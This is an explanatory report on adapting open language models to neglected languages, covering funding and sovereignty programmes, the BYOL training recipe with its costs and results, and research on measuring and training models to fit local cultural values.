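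Public money does not always go to needs the market neglects. The mission also supported EKA-1, an open model that covers English and all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Its developer's chief executive describes it as a model for banking, financial services and cybersecurity (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026). Banks can pay for their own software, but the government's stated aim is "strategic autonomy", and a ministry with that aim may reasonably back a model for them. The model will do little for a farmer unless somebody else adapts it again.

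Singapore's government pays for SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the models. Most speakers of these languages live in other countries, but Singapore's companies trade with them, and anyone in the region can download the models.

Bodhan AI, a non-profit that grew out of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, builds tools for a whole sector. In September 2026 it and the American chip company NVIDIA announced four open models for education, which transcribe speech, read scanned pages, translate and speak aloud. Each covers at least 22 languages. According to 葉 (2026), in *輝達助印度推多語言教育 AI 開放模型搶攻主權 AI 基礎建設*, the plan is to spare India's states from each building the same tools in incompatible formats. Education companies could then spend their money on lessons and software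 for teachers. In terms of the earlier inequality, Bodhan pays once for a fixed cost that every company would otherwise pay itself, so some small markets may become profitable.

### Needs that remain unserved

These projects tend to choose the same languages. Lelapa trained InkubaLM on Hausa, Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Xhosa, and all five are among MORENA's twelve. Researchers do the same, and CLEAR Global notes that the 20 most studied African languages account for a large share of all publications. A local firm needs fewer customers than a global one, but it still needs some, so it will start with the largest language that its bigger rivals serve badly.

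The Pretoria group's data gives an idea of how little text is available below that level. The group combined its own pages with the best existing open collections, which produced 18.6 billion tokens in 256 African languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half. The collection has fewer than a million tokens for each of 173 languages, and fewer than ten thousand for each of 86, at most the length of a long magazine article. Most African languages are not in the collection. LINGUA Africa supports work on a few very small languages, such as Tjwao and Doma, but a competition with 26 winners cannot reach many.

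People whose government is hostile to their language also have difficulty getting models adapted to it. A ministry will not pay for a tool that helps them organise, no company will profit from serving them if they are poor, and a foreign donor may need the government's permission to work in the country. Chair adds that funding only some of a country's languages can inflame existing political tensions.

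None of these projects mainly aims to serve people who disagree with most of their own language community, for instance on contraception or the role of women. Most measure success by the number of languages they cover, and a model can cover a language while reflecting only the views of the people who wrote its training text. Long-term maintenance of professional advice also has few sponsors. Donors like to fund a dataset or a first version, but a clinic needs someone to revise the answers whenever the treatment guidelines change.

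### Grants, rented computers and borrowed models

Grants pay for a fixed period. The state funded Te Hiku's platform, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020, so the original grant is near its end. Chair says Masakhane has been working with the Lacuna Fund, an older programme for datasets, to locate its datasets and keep them available. A project that loses its funding can also lose the people who know how its model works, and the model may stay in use with nobody to correct it.

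Projects that adapt models also depend on donors for computing. Credits for Microsoft's or Google's cloud cost the donor less than cash would, because the donor owns the machines, but they tie a project to that company's services and leave it with a bill when they run out. Gebru's institute, DAIR, estimated that a cluster of its own would cost $400,000 once, while equivalent cloud computing would cost almost $2 million a year. The cluster would pay for itself in about ten weeks if it were always busy. Gebru does not say how much of the estimate is for electricity, repairs and staff, and a small group that trains one model a year would leave most of the capacity idle. Sharing a cluster solves that problem. The University of Cape Town is planning a shared cluster for African researchers, but it would still depend on donors. IT-Online reports that the money comes from a £58 million British and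 Canadian aid programme.

Most groups also start from a model that somebody else built.

| Project | Maker | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| AfriqueGemma, for 20 African languages | McGill University, Canada | Google's Gemma 3 |
| DONDO, speech recognition for 27 African language varieties | Khaya AI, Ghana | W2v-BERT 2.0, from Meta |
| Swahili model for maternal health | Jacaranda Health, Kenya | Meta's Llama |
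| SEA-LION, recent versions | AI Singapore | Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba |
| Education models | Bodhan AI, India | NVIDIA's Nemotron models and software |
| MORENA | Vambo AI, South Africa | Trained from scratch |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot, India | Trained from scratch |

Adapting an existing model takes far less data than training one from scratch. McGill's researchers needed about 26 billion tokens to adapt Gemma to African languages, while developers pretrain general-purpose models on trillions (Featherless, *AfriqueGemma-12B*, 2026). Azunre's company was able to fine-tune an existing speech model on recordings of religious texts, the only transcribed audio available for many of its languages (Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues, *DONDO*, 2026). But each project inherits the base model's tokenizer, gaps and licence.

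Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. AI Singapore, which had built earlier versions of SEA-LION on Llama and Gemma, released one based on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. A government that wants independence from American technology may then end up relying on Chinese technology instead. Alibaba decided what the model learned about politically sensitive subjects, and a local group would have to test for that and retrain the model where it disagreed. Training from scratch avoids this, and MORENA shows that it need not be expensive. But MORENA is small, and small models generally have less knowledge and do worse at reasoning than large ones. A clinic that needs medical knowledge as well as fluent Shona may be better off with somebody else's large model.

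### Whether big companies' claims drive investment away

In 2022 Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a translation model for 200 languages, 55 of them African. Gebru says potential investors then told small language companies to close, saying Meta had solved the problem. She works with two of these companies, GhanaNLP and Lesan, which focuses on Ethiopian languages. She also says customers turned such firms away until they covered more languages. She adds that people at OpenAI and elsewhere told the firms they would soon go out of business and should sell their data instead.

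This is second-hand testimony, and Gebru names no investors. *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (2023) also argues that exaggerated claims divert resources from local startups. Gebru wrote it with Azunre and Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a founder of Lesan, as Rebernik notes, so two of its three authors run companies that compete with Meta's model. Those two are well placed to know what investors told them, but they also have an interest in the conclusion. Okolo and Tano write that investment in small organisations has fallen for this reason, but give no figures.

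There is another explanation for the lack of money. Hadgu himself has said that investors often ignore startups for African languages because the market is small, political support is weak and internet connections are poor, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *This company is building AI for African languages*. These problems would keep investors away even if Meta had announced nothing. The big companies have also provided some money. Google has given GhanaNLP more than $50,000, Meta gave Vambo $20,000, and Google's AI chief at the time invested in Lelapa. These sums are tiny compared with what the same companies spend on their own models, and they do not show that nobody lost an investor. Comparing investment before and after 2022 in companies whose languages Meta covered and companies whose languages it did not would provide much better evidence than either side has offered.

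It also matters whether the claims are true. Azunre considers Meta's translations into Ghanaian languages very poor, and says in Tech Labari's *Paul Azunre Is Building AI for Ghanaian Languages* that his group still covers more of these languages and usually translates better. If he is right and investors believed Meta, Ghanaians were left with a bad product and a weaker local alternative. But large models have improved a lot in low-resource languages since 2022. Where a global model now translates well, an investor who avoids a local translation company may be judging the competition correctly. Speakers would still have a good translator, but they could lose the local firm's knowledge of the country and any say in how their language data is used.

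Gebru proposes that small organisations form a federation, share data and sell through a single interface. A customer who needed both Twi and Amharic could then buy them in one place, while each organisation kept working in the languages it knows. This would meet customers' demand for wider coverage, whether or not Meta's announcement drove the investors away.

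## Teaching an open model a new language

A group that wants an open-weight model to work in a neglected language usually trains it on more text in that language, and then on examples of good answers. In January 2026, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab published a complete method for this, called BYOL ("Bring Your Own Language"). They tried it on Chichewa and Māori, and built a translation system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. They released their code and models, so a university in Malawi could repeat the work or build on the models.

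### Choosing a route and a base model

BYOL begins with a count of a language's words in the web collection FineWeb2. The count places the language in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low-resource | Up to 5 million | Translate questions into English and answers back |
| Low-resource | 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
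| Mid-resource | 2 billion to 100 billion | Light fine-tuning, for example for one field |
| High-resource | More than 100 billion | Little or no adaptation |

Chichewa and Māori are both in the low-resource tier. Zamir and colleagues describe the boundaries between tiers as rough, partly because a model may need less text to learn a language that resembles one it already handles.

The group then has to choose a base model and a translation system, and for most small languages no test exists to compare them. BYOL uses round-trip translation, as M-GATE does, but compares the two English versions with a formula instead of other models. The test has 1,250 sentences, 50 from each of 25 subjects, so it can show whether a system translates sport well but medicine badly. One of its measures, BLEU, scores two texts from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases they share. Google's Gemma 3 scored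 11, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 scored about 3. Among translation systems, Microsoft's own Azure Translator scored 45, Google Translate 42 and GPT-4o 34. Zamir and colleagues therefore trained Gemma and used Azure to produce some of the training text.

A base model's early lead in a language may not last. In *AfriqueLLM*, the project that produced AfriqueGemma, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained several open models on text mostly in 20 African languages. Before the training, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters averaged 55 out of 100 on tests in those languages, and Qwen 3 with 8 billion averaged 33. Afterwards both averaged 59, though Gemma was still better at translation. They suggest that Qwen's strong general abilities carried over once it had learned the languages. A group with text in only one small language might not have enough of it for Qwen to catch up. Short training runs with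 two or three base models would be a better guide for choosing between them than the round-trip test alone.

### Preparing the text

Chichewa pages from the web contain broken formatting and incoherent passages. Zamir and colleagues had a GPT-5 model rewrite each page and told it to correct the grammar, improve the order of ideas and remove toxic material. The model had to leave quotations from scripture unchanged and make each new version at least as long as the original, but no more than 40 percent longer. They also told it not to add unrelated facts, though a model that lengthens a text may still invent some of what it adds.

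They also had a model clean up educational web pages in English, then translated the pages into Chichewa with Azure. The final mixture has 433 million tokens, split equally among rewritten Chichewa, translated Chichewa and English. The English text helps the model keep its English. The Māori mixture has 745 million tokens.

Zamir and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma on four mixtures to find out which of these steps were worthwhile.

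| Training text | Average score in Chichewa |
|---|---|
| None (the original Gemma) | 39.95 |
| Chichewa web pages as found | 48.77 |
| The same pages, rewritten | 49.44 |
| Rewritten pages plus English | 49.60 |
| Rewritten pages, English and translated Chichewa | 51.82 |

The unedited pages produced about three quarters of the total gain. Rewriting them with GPT-5 added less than a point, so a group that cannot afford it could skip this step and lose little. Translated text added about two points, perhaps partly because it doubled the amount of Chichewa text.

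### Continued pretraining and fine-tuning

Continued pretraining starts from weights that already hold a great deal of knowledge. If Gemma has already learned from English text that heavy bleeding is dangerous, training on Chichewa text mainly has to connect the Chichewa words to that knowledge.

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. If it is too small, the model learns little of the new language, and if it is too large, the model loses what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yu and colleagues tried eight learning rates on the small Gemma. Raising the rate from 0.000001 to 0.00005 raised the translation score from 46 to 61 and lowered the score on a knowledge test from 36 to 35. At 0.0002, the knowledge score dropped to 27.5, close to what guessing would give. BYOL uses a rate of 0.00002 and goes through the text four times.

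The model can now continue a Chichewa text, but it still needs fine-tuning to become an assistant. BYOL's fine-tuning set has about 720,000 examples (438 million tokens), roughly half in English and half in Chichewa. Chichewa speakers wrote only 688 of the examples. A few thousand more come from a collection of professional translations, and Azure translated nearly all the other Chichewa examples from conversations in English and other European languages.

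### LoRA, a cheaper way to train

Full training changes every weight in the model, and the software has to store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. A computer that can run a model easily may therefore have too little memory to train it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of values to train. The weights in one layer of a model form a large table, *W*. LoRA leaves this table as it is and learns a correction, which it builds by multiplying two narrow tables:

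*W′ = W + B × A*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If *B* has 4,000 rows and 64 columns, and *A* has 64 rows and 4,000 columns, together they contain 512,000 numbers, about 3 percent as many. The correction can still change every entry in *W*, but only by combining 64 basic patterns, a number called the rank.

A low rank is often enough to teach a model a new format or tone, but a new language requires more. In Zamir and colleagues' tests of continued pretraining, LoRA at rank 64 raised the Chichewa average from 40.0 to 43.6, less than a third of the gain from full training. Rank 512 reached 49.6, about two points short of full training, but at that rank the narrow tables in the example would hold a quarter as many numbers as *W*, so the saving is smaller. A clinic could probably combine the two methods by taking a model that somebody else had fully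 trained on Chichewa and using LoRA to fine-tune it on answers its midwives had approved.

### Merging the new model with the old one

Training on Chichewa makes Gemma worse at many other languages and at following detailed instructions in English. Google's own fine-tuned Gemma still has these abilities. BYOL combines the two models with a formula that it applies to every parameter separately:

*M = G_PT + α(G_IT − G_PT) + β(E − G_PT)*

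*G_PT* is the parameter's value in Gemma after pretraining alone, and *G_IT* is its value after Google's fine-tuning. *E* is its value in the Chichewa expert, which Zamir and colleagues trained from the pretrained Gemma. The first bracket is the change from Google's fine-tuning, and the second is the change from the Chichewa training. The numbers α and β set how much of each change goes into the merged model, *M*.

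Suppose that one parameter is 1.0 in the pretrained Gemma, 1.4 in Google's fine-tuned version and 1.6 in the Chichewa expert. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.8, its merged value is

*1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.68*

This value is higher than in either trained model, because both changes increase the parameter and α and β add up to more than 1. Zamir and colleagues made α and β add up to 1, which keeps the merged value between the two. Their preferred setting, with α at 0.4 and β at 0.6, would give 1.52. Merging needs no further training, but both models must come from the same base, because parameters in the same position in unrelated models have different functions and averaging them would be meaningless.

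The merged model with 4 billion parameters averaged 50.9 in Chichewa, slightly more than the expert alone, and 65.3 in English, where both the expert and Google's version scored about 60. It also recovered most of the ability in other languages that the expert had lost. It solved 55 percent of coding problems, compared with 69 percent for Google's version, but that loss would matter little to a clinic. These scores do not measure whether merging also preserves safety training.

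### Results in Chichewa and Māori

Zamir and colleagues report an average gain of about 12 percent across 12 tests, which they count in points on a scale of 100.

| Model | Parameters | Chichewa | Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 37 | 37 |
| BYOL | 4 billion | 51 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 45 | 43 |
| BYOL | 12 billion | 55 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 50 | 46 |

The smaller BYOL model beats a Gemma model nearly seven times its size in both languages, and it can run on a much cheaper computer. But its lead in Chichewa comes mainly from tests such as choosing the sensible ending to a sentence. The large Gemma is well ahead on general knowledge (63 to 54), school science (66 to 50) and arithmetic problems (39 to 30). Knowledge matters more to a health service than choosing sentence endings, so the BYOL model with 12 billion parameters, which scored 66 on general knowledge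 in Chichewa, would be the better choice for a clinic with a computer that can run it.

The tests may also favour BYOL. Professionals translated only three of the 12, and Azure translated the rest. Azure had also produced much of the training text, so the BYOL models had already been trained on its style of Chichewa. This cannot explain the whole gain, because the small BYOL model also beat Google's model of the same size on Chichewa tests translated by people, by 54 to 45 on general knowledge and 55 to 29 on reading. The small BYOL model's narrow lead over the largest Gemma is less certain.

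Zamir and colleagues also compared written answers to 1,000 questions about short passages, with a GPT-5 model as the judge. In Chichewa, the judge rated the larger BYOL model above the largest Gemma 66 percent of the time and above GPT-4o 49 percent of the time. It rated the smaller BYOL model above the largest Gemma 47 percent of the time. By late 2026, GPT-4o is a weak model to compare against. The paper reports no ratings by Chichewa speakers, and answering a question from a passage that contains the answer is much easier than answering a worried patient's question.

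### The translation route for Inuktitut

Zamir and colleagues say a model trained on a few million words of a language would produce gibberish, so for languages in the lowest tier they combine translation software with a strong existing model. The user writes a question in Inuktitut, the software translates it into English, the model answers it, and the software translates the answer back.

This requires a good translator, which learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The proceedings of Nunavut's legislature supplied 1.3 million pairs, and the territory's government provided about 30,000 more from news articles and children's books. Zamir and colleagues added 70,000 pairs by back-translation, in which they machine-translated Inuktitut sentences into English and used the pairs to train the translator from English to Inuktitut. Any machine errors are in the English input, so the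 translator still learns to write Inuktitut from sentences that people wrote. A GPT-5 model corrects wrong words in the translator's output.

The system beat Azure Translator by 3.6 BLEU points when translating from Inuktitut into English and by 4.3 in the other direction. Zamir and colleagues then gave multiple-choice questions in Inuktitut to three OpenAI models, with and without translation into English. Translation raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by more than 14 points and that of GPT-5 by 11.5. All three still did better on the original English questions.

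The experiment covers only the first half of the route, because a model answering multiple-choice questions has no answer to translate back. A patient would need the answer translated back, and a mistranslated dose could do harm however good the English answer was. Inuktitut is a favourable case, because few languages in this tier have a legislature that publishes everything in two languages. For a language without such records, somebody would first have to pay people to translate many thousands of sentences.

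### What a small group would need

The computing is cheap. Yu and colleagues report that retraining the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 25 billion tokens took 16 NVIDIA H100 chips 9.1 hours, or 146 chip-hours. The 12-billion-parameter version took 64 chips 23.7 hours, or about 1,500 chip-hours. BYOL's Chichewa training goes through 433 million tokens four times and 438 million twice, for a total of 2.6 billion, about a tenth of Yu's total. At the same speed, it would take about 15 chip-hours for the smaller model and 160 for the larger, or about $45 and $480 if a chip rents for $3 an hour.

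Producing the text probably costs more. BYOL's English conversations contain 187 million tokens, and it translated a set of about the same size into Chichewa. At about four characters per token and an assumed price of $10 per million characters, that would cost about $7,500. Translating the English web pages for continued pretraining might add $4,000. A group could use a free translation model instead, but the translations would be worse. On BYOL's round-trip test, the better of two free models scored 23, compared with 45 for Azure.

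On these assumptions, a group could follow most of the recipe for roughly $17,000 plus wages. It would need fluent speakers, experts in the field the model is for, and, for perhaps a few months, an engineer who has trained models before. A speaker who checks 100 translated conversations a day would need 35 working days to check 1 percent of the 350,000.

*Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper method, using software that needs only the name of a language. GPT-OSS 120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, writes questions and answers in the language and translates a set of English conversations into it. The software then fine-tunes a small IBM model on the results. This costs less than $50 per language, and Devine and colleagues have done it for 54 languages, including Chichewa and Māori. On average, the small model gained 9.9 points in reading comprehension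 but only 1.9 in general knowledge.

The method depends on how well the teacher model handles the language. In Zamir and colleagues' Chichewa tests, GPT-OSS 120B averaged 33, below even Google's fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma, which scored 37. A model that learns Chichewa from such a teacher will also learn its mistakes. For $50, a group can find out whether people want a Chichewa assistant, but it should not use the resulting model for medical advice.

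### Errors and foreign content in translated text

A model trained on translated text also learns the translator's errors. If Azure regularly mistranslated a symptom into Chichewa, the BYOL models would learn the wrong word. Speakers who check a small sample may not catch the error, because a rare medical term may not appear in it.

Yu and colleagues tried adding about 4 million pairs of translated sentences, filtered for quality from an initial billion. The small Gemma's translations improved slightly. The larger Gemma's mathematics score fell from 30.9 to 29.6, and its translations got slightly worse. The differences are small enough to be chance, but Yu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more sensitive to poor text. They got better results with a smaller amount of English material translated by GPT-4.1.

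Even a perfect translation keeps the content of the original. An English page on pregnancy may be written for readers who have a refrigerator, a car and health insurance, and its Chichewa translation will be too. Zamir and colleagues themselves doubt that translation alone can remove the bias of language models, and call for communities to create more data of their own. A group with little money might therefore do better to spend it on a few thousand examples from local nurses than on another 100,000 translated conversations.

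### Small corpora and small models

Continued pretraining can also achieve very little. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, trained nine open models on ten African languages, one language at a time. They used filtered web text, ranging from 6 million words of Oromo to 152 million of Hausa. They made only one pass through it because more passes had not helped in a trial. The tests covered logic, general knowledge and mathematics. For models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the average score changed by at most half a point. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gained the most, from 33.0 to 36.3.

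BYOL's smallest model, with only 1 billion parameters, seems to contradict this, because continued pretraining raised its Chichewa average from 32 to 39. But most of the gain came from translation and sentence completion, which Meyer and Buys did not test. Its general knowledge score fell from 27 to 23, below the 25 expected from guessing. The two results are consistent if a very small model can learn to write a language but has too little knowledge to answer hard questions in it. In that case, an assistant that has to run on a cheap phone would need retrieval or a narrow set of tasks, no matter how much text its developers found.

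A model may learn languages with little text better if it is trained on them together. Yu and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model on 20 African languages, which did not improve its scores in five others (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof). They then added text in these five and 25 more languages. The average score in the five rose from 32 to 49, and scores in the original 20 did not fall. Ewe and Wolof had only about 18 million tokens each. Yu and colleagues did not train a model on any of the five separately, so the experiment cannot show how much the languages helped one another, but it does show that a language with little text can be added to a larger project with little loss in the others.

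Some languages still have too little text for this work. Yu and colleagues left out Tumbuka, spoken in northern Malawi, which had only 229,000 tokens in the collections they used. A Tumbuka speaker who comes to the clinic would gain nothing from the work on Chichewa unless the two languages are similar enough for some of it to carry over. The five languages that Yu and colleagues first left out give little reason to expect that.

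### New base models and training from scratch

Developers keep releasing better base models, and a group that has trained one in Chichewa has to run the training again each time it moves to a newer one. A LoRA correction fits only the weights it was trained with, and merging works only between models from the same base.

Yu and colleagues did this when Alibaba replaced Qwen 3 with Qwen 3.5. Before retraining, the new model with 4 billion parameters averaged 46 in the 20 African languages, up from 31 for the old one. After retraining, the new model averaged 57 and the old one 55, so a group could skip a release without losing much. It would also keep its text and tests, which cost far more than the computing. The greater risk is that its engineer will have left by the time a new base model is worth the effort.

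Training from scratch would free a group from depending on other companies' releases, but one language rarely has enough text for it. *ATLAS* (2025) compared training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with further training an existing multilingual model of the same size, in each of eight languages. The model trained from scratch overtook the other only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Yu and colleagues found 230 million tokens of Chichewa, so even the lower figure is more than 600 times what they had.

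Projects such as MORENA and Chariot-1 train from scratch on many languages together, which provides more text but also gives the model more to learn. *ATLAS* estimates that a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs about 2.7 times as much text in total, and a model 1.4 times as large, to keep the same quality in each. Training then takes almost four times as much computing. A national programme or a well-funded company may accept the extra computing to control the tokenizer and the training data. For a university group that wants one language, an existing open model is almost always a better starting point.

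## Fitting a model to local values

A model retrained on Chichewa text can still give the same advice as an American chatbot. If a young woman asks whether to take a job in the city against her parents' wishes, the model may answer in perfect Chichewa that she should follow her ambitions, while most people in her village would expect her to settle the matter with her family first. The answer would pass a language test, but the model's values, meaning the opinions and priorities its answers express, differ from those of the village.

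### Why fluency does not bring local values

A model can learn Chichewa grammar from any Chichewa text, including a translated American advice column, but its values depend on what the text says and on who chose the better answers during fine-tuning. Nearly all of BYOL's Chichewa conversations, for example, were translations. Societies that share a language can also have different values, as Brazil and Portugal do.

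In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also fit its speakers' values better. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma and three successive OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down the replies. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers then compared the share in favour on each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which interview representative samples in 92 countries.

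For Gemma, better language skills went with a better fit in all four languages. For OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models fitted worse. The best scores were only about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the topics by popularity exactly as the population does. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion when they wrote in Dutch. Three were closer to American than to Danish opinion when they wrote in Danish, but none showed this pattern in Portuguese.

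These models are now old, and all four languages have far more text than Chichewa. The study still shows that improving a model's language skills does not reliably improve its fit with local values. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied much more between attempts than people's answers vary between samples, and that this inconsistency was a better predictor of poor fit than language ability was. This means some of what looks like foreign values may be random variation.

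### Measuring the fit

Most tests put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with a population's. Suppose that 70 percent of people in a country agree that adult children should obey their parents, and 30 percent disagree. A researcher asks a model the same question 100 times, and it agrees 40 times and disagrees 60 times. One simple measure of the distance between them is half the sum of the differences:

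*½ × (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30*

A distance of 0 means that the two sets of answers match, and 1 means that they do not overlap at all. Here the distance is 0.30, because 30 of the model's 100 answers would have to change to match the population. The distance alone doesn't show how a model fails, since a model that agreed all 100 times would also be 0.30 away, even though it would give only the majority's answer.

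Many researchers instead place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces ten survey questions to two coordinates. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time the same survey but reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. The answers often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, one standard deviation of the differences between countries. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also found that several models' choices depended on whether an answer appeared as option A or option B.

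The available answer options matter too. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured how much the answers of 12 models varied when they repeated or reworded a question, and compared this with the spread between models. The variation within a model exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Yet all ten models that they could place on the map, including models from China, landed in its self-expression half. The other two refused to answer some of the questions.

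Nguyen and Ahmad define the signal as the difference between models, so the 42 percent failure rate overstates the problem. If every model gives nearly the same Western answer to a question, the signal is tiny and the question fails, even though it has measured the shared leaning well. Their result casts serious doubt on any one model's exact position, but little on whether models lean West.

Comparisons between models also seem reliable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature moved scores by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. A local group could therefore use such a test to compare its model before and after training, as long as it asked the same questions in the same set of wordings and orders both times.

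It should also test the model on the kinds of requests it will receive. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models' answers to a values questionnaire barely correlated (0.04) with how the same models completed descriptions of concrete situations. A maternity clinic would learn more from testing a model on a hundred realistic patient questions than from asking its opinion on obedience.

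### Whether locally built models fit better

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones and found that the Indian models fitted Indian values no better, although local developers often promise a model that understands their culture. With questions in plain English, every Indian model was farther from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States was. Asking in Hindi, or telling the model that it was an average Indian, changed little.

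When asked in one question whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53 percent of Indians called it very or somewhat good and 17 percent very bad. Sarvam AI's model Sarvam-M put a 98 percent probability on "very bad". Since 63 percent of Americans chose that answer, the model's answers were more uniform than those of either public.

Several of the Indian models are retrained versions of global ones, so comparing each with its original directly tests what the local training added. Sarvam-M is built on a model from the French company Mistral. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with the left hand, Mistral's model answered 61 percent correctly and Sarvam-M 35 percent, which is close to guessing. There were only 29 such questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but two other Indian models also did worse on questions about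 Indian culture than the models they were built from.

The researchers also had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with suggestions from a model. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told it that the user was Indian, it named Indian foods and festivals but described them as a tourist brochure would.

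*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in knowledge of six countries, using questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. GPT-4o scored 88 percent on the Korean questions, while HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 72. The exception was China, where Alibaba's largest model beat GPT-4o by 85 to 82. GPT-4o is probably much larger than most of the local models, so its lead may have little to do with where the models were built. Comparing Sarvam-M with its own base model avoids this problem.

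Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* takes the opposite view, that models built for a culture usually portray it more accurately, but reports no test of this. Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data, because several of the Indian models were trained on instructions machine-translated from English. If they are right, local ownership will improve the fit only when the owners also collect local material. Their tests cover one country, and the Indian models had at most 24 billion parameters, so a larger model with better data might do well.

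### Training a model on people's choices

Developers can change a model's values by having people read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model on these pairs directly. For each pair, the training software computes a loss, a number that it tries to make smaller:

*loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c) / π₀(c) ) − log( π(r) / π₀(r) ) ] )*

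The chosen answer is *c* and the rejected one is *r*. *π* is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and *π₀* is the probability it gave before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to its original behaviour.

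Fitting a model to a community's values is harder when its members disagree. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and 70 of 100 people prefer the first. If training reaches the lowest possible average loss, the odds of the first answer over the second become (70/30)^(1/β), where β is a training setting. With β at 1, the model gives the two answers in the same 70 to 30 proportion as the community. With β at 0.5 the proportion is 84 to 16, and at 0.1, a common setting, the second answer almost disappears. Training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss in practice, but the choice of β can still determine how much of a minority's view survives.

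DPO also discards people's reasons. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which people judged generated images of public space on several criteria and could declare a tie. To train on these judgments with DPO, the project had to reduce them to one preferred image per pair.

### Giving people a real choice

People can express a preference only between the answers in front of them. A grieving person may want a reply that affirms their faith, but their choice will not show this if every answer offered is secular. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) examined how common this problem is by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, while 21 language models answering in English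 gave almost entirely secular, self-expressive answers. The models' answers matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

Taking answers from many models did not help, because the models resembled one another. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" worked much better, raising the average share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. When the researchers then trained models towards a particular set of values, a judge preferred the trained model to the original 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about half the time when the training answers came from ordinary sampling. The judge was GPT-4o, which had also labelled the training pairs, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such values but does not show whether people would like the result.

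Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 questions, so a developer can see where they disagree. The project paid between $28 and $90 an hour, which few local groups could afford. A clinic could still use the method on a small scale by having a model write deliberately different answers and asking patients and midwives to compare them.

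In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this human work with existing surveys. They took the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 pairs of replies. They then trained a small Llama model with DPO for each of five countries and compared each one with GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures. The gap between the model and the country shrank by 16 percent for Japan and 28 percent for India. Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by at most 6 percent.

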